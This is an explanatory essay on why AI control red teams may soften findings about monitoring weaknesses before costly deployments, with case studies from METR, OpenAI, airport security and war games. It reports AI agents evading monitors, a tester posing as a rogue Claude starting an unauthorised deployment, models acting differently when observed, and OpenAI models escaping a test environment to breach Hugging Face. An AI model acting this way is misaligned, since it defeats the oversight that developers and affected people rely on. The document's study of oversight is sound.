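# Incentives for AI red teams to report control weaknesses when delaying deployment is costly

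## What control red teams do and who decides on release

A red team is a group, inside or outside a company, that looks for flaws by acting as an adversary would. Companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use red teams to test their models and the safeguards around them. Finding a serious flaw can delay a release and cost the company a great deal of money. Red teamers often work for that company or need its permission to test, so they may have a reason to search less thoroughly or understate what they find. Proposed remedies include testers who are independent of the company, payments for each flaw found, checks on the testers themselves, and rights to publish findings.

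The term "red team" comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity specialists borrowed it for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a network or building. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, traced this history in its account of a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. It found the practice mature in cybersecurity but much less well defined in AI, where the participants knew of no agreed best practices. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined AI red teaming broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", but what testers did in practice was narrower. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events. It describes a common routine in which organisers gather a group of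 critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results. To provoke it, participants mostly typed prompts or had software generate them.

### When the AI system is the adversary

Much of this work concerns misuse. The tester poses as someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and finds a flaw if the model gives help it should have refused.

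A control red team, by contrast, suspects that the AI system itself may act against its instructions. This matters in practice because companies now run models as agents, which write code, execute commands and work on internal computers with little supervision. A control measure is a safeguard, such as monitoring or restricted access, meant to prevent harm even if the AI system is untrustworthy. One common kind is a second program that reads what an agent does and flags suspicious actions. A control weakness is a flaw that could let a harmful action by an AI system get past a control measure. The control red team assumes the system will misbehave and examines whether the safeguard would still prevent harm. Other kinds of research study how likely the misbehaviour is.

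*Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode page from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a red-team exercise in which a human tester played an AI adversary. The tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic with instructions to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to start an unauthorised operation without getting caught.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used the findings of that exercise in a wider assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) groups the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). Control red teaming mainly provides evidence about opportunity. METR concluded that agents at the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity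 to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

Good results in misuse testing are weak evidence that a model's controls work. A model that refuses every dangerous request from the public may still do its daily work under a flawed monitor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly separates "loss of control" from cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and manipulation, and the category includes a model that evades the controls of its developer or user.

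### One finding, from test to release

Suppose a company's monitor misses one kind of action by its AI agents. Several groups handle that flaw before anyone decides how it should affect a release.

A monitor gets tested only if someone puts it on the list of things to test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that a company's internal teams generally make the first choice of areas, because they know the model and have seen the earlier results. Outside experts then refine or broaden that choice. The company also chooses which version the testers get, and each option has a drawback. An early version lacks the final safeguards, so findings about it may be obsolete by the time of release. Testers can observe the safeguards exactly as they operate only after release, when people are already using the system. Red teams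 also have limited time and scope. According to METR's *Updates*, the exercise at Anthropic covered a subset of the company's monitoring and security systems, so a monitor outside that subset would have gone untested without anyone being negligent.

The next step is the search for weaknesses, which a company can assign to its own staff, a hired firm, a nonprofit or a government institute. The larger developers use a mixture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, to which the company had started to give employee-like access, along with SecureBio, a biosecurity specialist, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI also works with the American and British government institutes for AI testing. Its outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and the company offers to pay all of them, though some decline, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with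 external testing* (2025). Each arrangement puts different pressures on the evaluator. The teams can be very small. In 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spent three weeks on OpenAI's internal monitoring.

A tester who finds a weakness in the monitor must then rate its severity. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI asks its testers to record the exchange that revealed the problem, the problem's category, a risk level on a scale such as low, medium and high, and how they chose that level. OpenAI has measurable thresholds for judging findings about cyberattacks, but it describes its tiers for loss of control as still exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. The rating of a control weakness therefore depends heavily on judgement about how often the action the monitor missed would occur, how much damage it could do and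 whether another safeguard would catch it.

Judgements about severity can decide the outcome. After one of its models misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI replayed a small set of the old cases with new monitoring in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company reported that the ones they missed were all of low severity. Someone who graded those misses as more severe would think less well of the safeguards, even though the number of misses was the same.

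The written report may exist in more than one version. For its 2026 assessment, METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public details could be published, and METR then wrote the public report. Readers also need to know what information a report is based on. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states at the top that the reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, that their review was relatively lightweight and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. (Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.) The paper reviews a company's argument and doesn't report the results of a red-team search, but scope and access also determine how far readers can rely on a red team's report.

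After receiving the report, the company can repair the monitor, add a second safeguard behind it, restrict what the agents can access, delay release, or accept the remaining risk. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless further measures bring the risk down. If it deploys, it documents why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Outside testers have found weaknesses in monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI use in practice. OpenAI has said that it patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim as of the Reuters story *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026), so the evidence for the repairs came from OpenAI itself.

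Finally, the decision-maker, who may be a person or a body, decides whether deployment goes ahead. Under OpenAI's published procedure, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It judges the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* itself, the company's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These roles may change, because the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

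The red team supplies evidence to this procedure but has no vote in it and no stop authority, the formal power to halt or postpone deployment. OpenAI says it judges holistically whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, considering red-team results alongside automated tests, expert consultations and other material. If a tester finds a weakness in a monitor and grades it "high", the executives may see only a paragraph about it, written by someone else, in a much longer document.

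### Deployment inside the company

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by the public or inside the company that built it. Internal use is easy to forget because "release" suggests a public launch. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model can do harm before the public can use it. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it in secret, and AI agents pursuing their own goals may sabotage research or copy themselves to outside computers. A test just before the public launch comes too late to prevent these harms, although testing before sale suits products like cars and toys, where the main risk falls on the buyer.

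The last case is the most relevant to control red teams, and OpenAI's governance framework partly covers it. The framework applies to some internal deployments, specifically for the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the approval it describes can extend to continued development and internal use. Practice may be some way behind the framework. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

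Once internal use counts as deployment, a delay can slow the company's own research, and with it the next model, as well as lose sales. Pausing training also slows research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. Before the pause, an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites preliminary evidence that a coming model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and says that rapid internal progress had made the work on safeguards more urgent.

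How much research a company forgoes in such a pause depends on how much AI now speeds up its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this speedup at Anthropic. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the removed evidence also allowed more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it. Even without a firm figure, the more AI helps with research, the more a company slows down if a control weakness in internal monitoring leads it to keep its best model from its own researchers, at a time when its rivals may not be doing the same.

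### What an empty report can mean

CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly says that independent evaluations give a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and that the science is too new for them to certify a system as safe. So when a control red team reports nothing serious, the system may be sound, or the search may have been weak.

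A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the difference. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that a serious control weakness exists, and let *d* be the chance that the team finds and reports it if it does. Assume that the team never reports a flaw that is not there. After an empty report, the chance that a weakness exists all the same is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If the chance of such a flaw starts at 50 per cent (*p* = 0.5), an empty report from a team that would catch nine in ten lowers it to about 9 per cent. An empty report from a team that would catch only two in ten lowers it to about 44 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. The two reports look the same, and the decision-maker seldom knows *d*. CSET would like comparisons of the form "system A was red-teamed well in comparison to system B", but treats them as still to be developed. Cotra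 (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the broader complaint that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

Even an honest and energetic team may have a low *d*. Human testers may miss a route that a more capable AI system would find. Testers who study the model's own behaviour face another problem. Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a model that knows it is being observed may behave differently elsewhere, and that evaluators have to guess how.

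These uncertainties allow incentives to influence a red team's work without outsiders noticing. A car crash test follows a fixed procedure, so an engineer who skipped half of it would leave a gap in the data. A red team has discretion over nearly everything that matters, including which ideas to pursue and when to give one up. Outsiders can count the days and people involved, but they can't easily tell whether a tester spent the third week on the most promising line of attack or on one that was never likely to work.

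## What counts as softening a finding

A red team softens a finding when, because of the finding's consequences, it reports less than the evidence warrants or searches less thoroughly than it otherwise would have. For a control red team, the most important consequence is usually a delayed deployment, but embarrassment or the loss of a client would also count.

A tester softens a finding by grading it as less severe than they would have, on the same evidence, with no launch in sight. For example, a tester might find that a monitor misses one kind of action and grade the control weakness "medium" a week before a launch. If they would have graded it "high" without the launch, they softened the finding. A "medium" they would have given anyway may still be wrong, but not because of the launch. Nobody can check what grade a real tester would have given without the launch, so softening is hard to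 prove even when everyone agrees that a report was too mild.

A tester may soften a finding without lying, by stopping the search because another bad result would be unwelcome and sincerely believing it was finished. A manager outside the red team can also soften a finding by trimming a candid report before it reaches the decision-maker.

### Six forms, in the order of the work

A company might plan to launch a model in two weeks and ask a red team to test the monitors that watch its AI agents.

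Softening can begin before testing, when the scope is set. For example, if staff suspect that one of a company's three monitors is weak, someone might leave it off the list until "the next round". Softening can also happen during testing, through reduced effort. A tester who notices something odd might repeat attacks that have already failed instead of following it up, knowing that a follow-up could threaten the launch. Even if every sentence in the final report is accurate, the report can mislead readers who assume the team looked harder than it did.

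A team can soften a finding by lowering its severity rating. For example, a tester writes "medium" when the evidence supports "high", because "high" would trigger a review by senior executives. The team can also keep the rating but describe the evidence vaguely. "The monitor missed the action in 40 of 50 trials" becomes "coverage was inconsistent under some conditions", which is true but gives the decision-maker very little information.

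Delivering a report late or limiting who receives it can soften a finding without changing the text. A tester might finish in time, request another round of unnecessary checks, and send the report the day after launch. Or a candid report might arrive on time but go only to the engineer who maintains the monitor, so the executives approve the launch without seeing it.

A NIST red-teaming exercise is a probable example of restricted circulation in AI. In October 2024, around 40 researchers took part in the two-day exercise in Arlington, Virginia, under a programme of NIST, the US government's standards institute. They found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, but the government never released the results. A participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group's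 report on the vulnerabilities never came out, noted that this was in January 2025, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. The researchers had written up what they found, and if the press account is right, the feared consequence was political and unrelated to a product launch.

Narrow scope and reduced effort are the hardest forms of softening to detect, because no stronger version of the finding exists. An investigator can check for lowered severity or gentle wording by comparing a draft with the final text, but checking for reduced effort requires working out what the team would have found if it had kept going.

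### Changes that are not softening

A red team can also understate a weakness by honest error. For example, it may test a monitor with the wrong settings and overstate how well the monitor works. This is not softening, because the consequences of the finding did not influence the result, but it misinforms the decision-maker just as badly. Looking at many corrections together can help distinguish the two. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a system look safer and sometimes more dangerous. If nearly every late correction makes it look safer, either the first drafts tended to exaggerate the danger or something other than error explains the pattern.

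Companies also have real secrets, including security details that would help an attacker. Removing them softens a finding only if readers would judge the risk differently with the information restored. For example, Sato, who works at METR, wrote in an online comment that no removal from an earlier METR report on an OpenAI model affected METR's conclusions or tone. The removed material included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. A redaction statement is an evaluator's public note saying whether removed information mattered to its conclusions. It helps only if readers trust the evaluator's judgement of what mattered.

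Dropping a claim because the evidence doesn't support it is good work, but to outsiders it can look the same as softening. Publishing both the original and the revised version lets readers check whether anything was toned down. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, and recommended the original, which assessed the company's report as METR had first received it. METR (2026) also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, each with an appendix listing the differences.

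A decision-maker, such as OpenAI's leadership, may read the full finding and accept the risk. That decision might be reckless, but it doesn't soften the finding, and someone identifiable is responsible for the consequences. If the executives saw only a mild summary, they accepted a smaller risk than the one the red team found, and whoever wrote the summary may have softened the finding.

### A hard case: METR's 2026 pilot

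METR's account of how it produced its *Frontier Risk Report* is a good test of the definition because METR disclosed its own compromises. The four companies it assessed had no right to approve the public report, but they could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information. METR noted this explicitly only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a specific note.

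METR added that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions during it. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

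There is a reasonable case for calling this softening. METR said it made some choices partly because of how companies would react, which meets the second part of the definition. The choices also favoured the companies. The only weak claims METR described leaving out were unflattering ones, and if it would have kept equally weak but flattering claims, the report as a whole was more favourable than the evidence supported. "Solidly defensible" is also a demanding standard. A claim can fall short of it and still probably be true, and a report about risk can include such a claim and state how uncertain it is. The report would have been little help to a reader who wanted to know which company had the weakest safeguards.

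On the other hand, a claim that is both shaky and irrelevant has little claim to a place in any report. The missing details supported conclusions that METR published anyway, and its conclusion about rogue deployments was not mild. METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR's conflict-of-interest policy also commits it to disclosing conflicts it cannot remove, as it did in the note about relationships. METR says that it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

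METR's high bar for contesting redactions looks closest to softening, because METR withheld evidence from readers partly to protect a relationship. This probably affected the supporting detail more than the conclusions. The omitted claims are harder to judge without knowing how weak they were and whether METR held favourable claims to the same standard.

The silent exit softens a finding only if a company uses it. A company that received an alarming private report could have left, and the public would have read a reassuringly normal report about the companies that stayed. The company, not METR, would then have narrowed the scope after the test. Under such terms, readers can't tell from the published report whether a fifth company joined and withdrew.

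### Airport tests before September 2001

Official documents describe three older cases outside AI. These cases are probably unrepresentative of who softens findings, because in each one a tester or a manager objected, and nobody would have objected if a red team had quietly softened its own results.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Its four to eight agents tried to get past airport security unannounced. Local FAA staff ran separate tests under rules meant to be fair to the airlines. They put a mock explosive in an uncluttered bag, where an X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team hid theirs in a cluttered bag, as a terrorist might.

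Bogdan Dzakovic, who joined the team in 1995, alleged that FAA managers had suppressed its findings to protect the airline industry. The Department of Transportation's inspector general investigated, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal employees, sent the results to the President. The inspector general found that the red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, and that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and endangered the public. The inspector general did not find that managers had deliberately covered anything up.

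The clearest failure was that FAA headquarters wrote to airlines about the problems the red team had found but did not routinely share those letters with the team or with the field offices responsible for following up. Headquarters also didn't track whether anyone fixed the problems locally. This had the effect of restricted circulation, but without evidence that managers acted because of the consequences, it doesn't meet the definition of softening. The Special Counsel observed that deliberate suppression and gross neglect had the same result for aviation security. They call for different remedies, because a tracking system can cure neglect, but a manager who wants to suppress a finding can keep it out of the system.

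Some of Dzakovic's allegations, if true, would show other forms of softening. In one, the team planned 60 tests of checked-baggage screening at Frankfurt in 1996, and screeners missed the first 13 mock explosives. The FAA suspended testing to let the airlines improve, resumed months later, and stopped for good after 18 more misses. Dzakovic thought managers were avoiding bad news. The inspector general replied that the FAA had expected poor results and wanted them as evidence for Congress that better equipment needed funding, and that an FAA regional manager had trained screeners afterwards without the red team's knowledge. Stopping 29 tests early probably hid little, because screeners who caught even one device in ten would miss 31 in a row only about 4 per cent of the time, if each test were independent.

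Another allegation was that in August 1999 the team's manager, Leo Boivin, ordered agents to give local FAA security managers advance notice of their visits. Boivin had given this order for tests of one type of explosives-detection machine because, he said, agents kept finding the machines out of service. The inspector general found that the failure rate rose slightly after the order, which counts against the idea that notice made the tests easier. Dzakovic answered that most agents had ignored the order and that the mock devices had meanwhile become harder to recognise. Either could have hidden an effect of the notice, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether notice made the tests easier.

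Dzakovic also said that Boivin had told him to omit an airline manager's remark, "When it gets this busy, we can't do security," from a report on San Juan airport. That would have been softening a finding on a superior's orders. Boivin denied giving the instruction, a colleague could not remember the remark, and the inspector general could not substantiate the allegation.

The evidence suggests that any softening happened above the red team, which kept reporting failures. The new Transportation Security Administration still barred every former member of the team from its covert testing. The agency's head, Admiral James Loy, presented this as a way to remove concerns about mismanagement, but the Special Counsel objected that the inspector general had faulted the managers, not the testers.

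### The guards at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes and dismantles parts of nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its guards worked for a contractor, Wackenhut, and practised against mock attackers in live tests that cost between $50,000 and $85,000 each. On 26 June 2003 the guards won all four scenarios they faced, although computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site manager became suspicious of the results.

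Inspectors found in the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two guards taking part in a performance test had watched the simulations of all four scenarios the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. The inspectors still called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them, because the guards would have known from the early events in each simulation which attack was coming.

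This is closest in effect to reduced effort. The mock attackers tried as hard as ever, but the test was much less able to expose a weakness. The people under test had weakened it, not the attackers or, on the published evidence, their superiors. The inspectors heard conflicting accounts of who had authorised the viewing and, for privacy reasons, gave the details only to the site manager. Something similar would happen to a control red team if engineers learned its planned attacks and adjusted a monitor to catch only those.

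The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and guards had used tape, mud or Vaseline to cover the sensors that register simulated gunshots. The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it. Two Wackenhut employees named in the allegations denied giving out test information. They said guards trained most for attacks on the site's most vulnerable areas, where the tests were also concentrated, so ordinary preparation could look like a tip-off.

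That explanation can't account for the viewing in June 2003. Wackenhut also had a financial interest in good results, since it helped plan the tests, supplied the defenders and earned a fee that depended partly on its performance. The inspectors recommended that the department reconsider whether one contractor should both plan a test and defend against it. The test was spoiled and the fee was a plausible motive, but the inspectors did not establish that anyone had acted to protect it.

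The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) reports that test material leaked again nine years later. Federal officials had e-mailed a security test to the site's operating contractor for review. The contractor forwarded it for comment to a manager of the guard force, who was not authorised to handle it and passed it to two other officers. Oak Ridge Today (2012) reported that the inspector general had found no evidence of cheating but questioned some of the testimony. Carelessness alone could explain the e-mails, but that would not have made the test any more useful.

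### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the U.S. Joint Forces Command organised an exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces to assess a new way of fighting called Rapid Decisive Operations. More than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations, according to the command's final report. Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, led the opposing force, Red, against the American side, Blue. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, had publicly promised "free play" in which Van Riper could win, according to a later account in The Spokesman-Review.

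In the Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise, Red struck early and sank much of Blue's fleet. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience worked out the damage, but the exercise's controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), they reached this figure by counting the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". As an assessment of the battle, the ruling is a clear case of lowered severity.

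The same episode included an honest correction. The naval officer learned that a software limitation had stopped Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. He removed every hit by such missiles and concluded that one of the ships Blue lost, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived. The controllers' revision also made Blue's losses look smaller, but they made it to meet the needs of the exercise rather than to follow the evidence.

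The controllers also restricted what Red could do. They barred it from starting significant attacks at night and refused its requests to use chemical weapons. From 29 July, the exercise director gave instructions directly to Van Riper's subordinate. Controllers later scripted a surrender on two of the four disputed islands so that Blue would have to plan an attack on only the other two. Van Riper judged each restriction by its effect on the assessment. He considered some minor, but called the cumulative effect of the scripting very significant.

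Kernan defended the exercise at a press briefing, recorded in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Live ships had to stay in approved lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so Blue's fleet sat much closer to the enemy than the Navy would have placed it. Staff had switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because these kept attacking commercial traffic. The transport planes were available for only 36 hours, which left no time to wait for a simulated chemical attack to clear. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance, though he regretted having used the phrase "free play". He also said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, which doesn't fit well with the theory that the command set out to approve everything.

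These are good reasons to restart a battle. Thousands of soldiers had come to train, and refloating a fleet is not softening if the record shows that it sank and why. It becomes softening when someone counts Blue's later success as evidence that the concept works. Kernan's explanation accounts for the restrictions, but a scripted result is still not a test. In its final report, the command called the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", although in its own post-mortem it also conceded that scripting had ensured a Blue victory. Any softening came from the controllers and the command, not from Van Riper, who had complained in writing before the exercise ended.

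Outsiders who wanted to check Kernan's account of the exercise against Van Riper's critical report waited 22 years to see even part of it. Kernan said in September 2002, about five weeks after the report's date, that he had read it, but that releasing anything before he had briefed the defence secretary would be unprofessional. The National Security Archive (2024), a research organisation, says one of its staff requested the report in 2013 and the Pentagon declassified part of it eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it. Some of that secrecy was probably legitimate, because Van Riper had classified the report himself and it discussed real weapons.

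## Why a costly delay may lead a red team to soften its findings

In the airport and war-game cases, the testers themselves kept reporting failures, and any softening happened above them. A control red team at an AI company might behave just as well. The argument that it may not has four premises:

1. Delaying deployment is costly to the company.
2. Some of that cost reaches the red team.
3. Softening is hard to detect.
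4. The harm from a missed control weakness is uncertain, arrives later and falls mostly on other people.

If all four hold, a tester who softens a finding avoids a cost now and will probably never pay for having done so.

### What a delay costs the company

Delay costs a company sales and slows its research, but outsiders can't reliably estimate either loss. A hypothetical model expected to earn $6 billion a year would earn about $500 million less if it were released a month late, unless customers waited for it. Companies sometimes accept such costs. For example, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as discussed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

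One objection is that a company also gains from learning about a flaw early. An AI agent that evades a monitor and destroys a customer's data could cost the company far more than a month of sales, and engineers can usually repair a monitor more cheaply before a launch than after an accident. On this view, a sensible company would welcome a red team's report of a flaw.

A company probably should want to hear about a control weakness even when fixing it delays deployment, but the people inside the company don't share its gains and losses evenly. A product manager with a launch date suffers from the delay immediately, while an accident caused by the weakness, if one ever happens, may come after someone else has taken over the job. So a delay can be in the company's interest and still be unwelcome to the people the tester deals with every day.

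### How the cost reaches a tester

An employee who reports a serious flaw the week before a launch may lose a little money on company shares, but the harm to their relationships with colleagues may be much greater. Those colleagues have worked on the launch for months, and some may have a say in the employee's next promotion.

Outside evaluators also depend on the company for future access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes evaluators as dependent on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the company controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays for one. *Who Can Evaluate AI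 Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that evaluators may have incentives to soften findings if they depend on the developer for future work or become close to its staff.

These warnings are informed, but none measures what happened to an evaluator after a harsh report. Researchers have measured something similar in accounting. Large companies on US stock markets pay outside auditors to examine their "internal controls", the procedures that keep financial reports accurate (unrelated to AI control). An auditor who finds a serious weakness must issue an adverse opinion.

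Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, found that local audit offices that issued more adverse opinions grew more slowly. The slowdown came from clients that had not received such an opinion, which suggests that companies avoid an office with a reputation for strictness. Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses* gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 885 offices of 358 firms over 13 years. When an office reported a serious weakness at one or more clients, its fees grew by about 8 per cent less the following year than they otherwise would have. This was in addition to the fees it lost when those clients changed auditors.

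Ashleigh Bakke, Elizabeth Cowle and their colleagues found that individual audit partners who signed adverse opinions also faced negative consequences, according to Thomson Reuters' *Study finds negative impact on audit partners*. The consequences were greatest when the opinion was more subjective and the client more important. Both conditions are common in control red teaming. The severity of a control weakness is largely a matter of judgement, and only a few companies build the most advanced models, so each is likely to be an important client.

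The comparison deserves less weight for two reasons. Strict offices may differ from lenient ones in ways the researchers could not observe, such as by serving weaker companies. And a listed company can choose among many audit firms, while few organisations have METR's standing as evaluators. Under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators, so either company would attract attention if it dropped one after a bad report. A well-known evaluator therefore has some bargaining power, but a small testing firm with one large client, or a junior employee, has much less.

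### Why softening is hard to trace

A red team that softens its findings by putting in less effort leaves no stronger draft to compare with its report, and even softening in writing can be difficult to prove. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes hearings in 2000 at which the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, tried to show that consulting work had corrupted auditors. The commission looked for an e-mail or memo showing deliberate bias, and lobbyists for the accounting industry replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. Moore and colleagues compare the task to proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. The general connection may be strong, but each case has too many other possible causes.

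A second team's tests or an accident may later expose a flaw in a monitor that the first team missed, but that won't show why the first team missed it. The team can say it ran out of time, and this will often be true. Some testers told Axios in 2026 that they now get days to study a model before release, where they once got weeks. Several groups of testers may also share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. Under such conditions, a team that deliberately searches less thoroughly produces much the same report as one that searches honestly but in a hurry.

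### Who bears the harm

A control weakness may cause harm next month or never. If harm occurs, the tester may have moved to another team, and the victim may have no connection with the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

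The same incident is also good evidence against this premise. The harm occurred during testing, not years later, and the public soon knew which company was responsible. Safety experts said that OpenAI's own policies should have required it to pause development of the models. OpenAI paused training that August, which suggests that a containment failure can become expensive for the developer within weeks.

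It is less clear that individual testers would lose much from a failure than that the company would. Many people share responsibility for a test environment, so a tester who overlooked a flaw in one part of it could reasonably expect to lose little if the whole environment failed.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a tester has found a serious control weakness. A full report will delay deployment, and a softened one won't. The tester's choice depends on six quantities:

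- *v* is what the tester gains by reporting in full, including professional credit and a clear conscience.
- *q* is the chance that someone later traces the softening to the tester.
- *L* is what the tester loses if that happens.
- *D* is the delay cost to the company.
- *s* is the share of the delay cost that falls on the tester, for example through equity.
- *k* is the personal cost of having caused the delay, such as damaged relationships or a missed promotion.

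A full report leaves the tester with *v* − *sD* − *k*. A softened report leaves the tester with an average loss of *qL*. Reporting in full is therefore the better choice for the tester when

*v* + *qL* > *sD* + *k*.

In an invented example, the tester owns 2 million dollars of equity in a company worth a trillion dollars, so the tester's share, *s*, is two millionths. The delay would cost the company 500 million dollars. The tester puts the personal cost of causing it at 50,000 dollars, the chance of discovery at 2 per cent and the loss from discovery at 1 million dollars.

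The tester's share of the delay cost is then only 1,000 dollars. Adding the personal cost brings the price of a full report to 51,000. Softening has an expected cost of 20,000, so the tester reports in full only if doing so is worth more than 31,000 dollars to them for other reasons. Changing the chance of discovery or the delay cost moves that figure a long way:

| Invented case | Expected loss from softening (*qL*) | Cost of full report (*sD* + *k*) | *v* must exceed |
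|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $20,000 | $51,000 | $31,000 |
| Chance of discovery rises to 6% | $60,000 | $51,000 | No gain needed |
| Delay costs $10 billion, chance stays at 2% | $20,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 |
| Delay costs $10 billion, chance rises to 6% | $60,000 | $70,000 | $10,000 |

A delay might cost the company 10 billion dollars if it came shortly before a share sale and news of it lowered the company's value by 1 per cent. The tester's shares would then lose 20,000 dollars in value, which is enough to matter but less than half the personal cost. The loss on shares would match the personal cost only if the delay cost the company 25 billion dollars.

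This is somewhat surprising, because share ownership is the conflict of interest that outsiders notice first. Auditing standards forbid auditors to hold investments in the firms they audit, although *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, by Bazerman and Lowenstein, reports that partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers regularly broke the rule. A similar ban for red teams would remove very little of the pressure on the tester in the example. It would matter more for a senior executive with $200 million of equity, who would lose $100,000 from the original delay.

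The result depends heavily on the guess about the personal cost. If it were 10,000 dollars, a full report would cost the tester 11,000, and the 2 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to make full reporting worthwhile. There are no published data on how causing a delay affects a red teamer's career, so nobody knows which figure is closer. The expected cost is also lower if the decision-maker might launch anyway, because the report might then not cause a delay.

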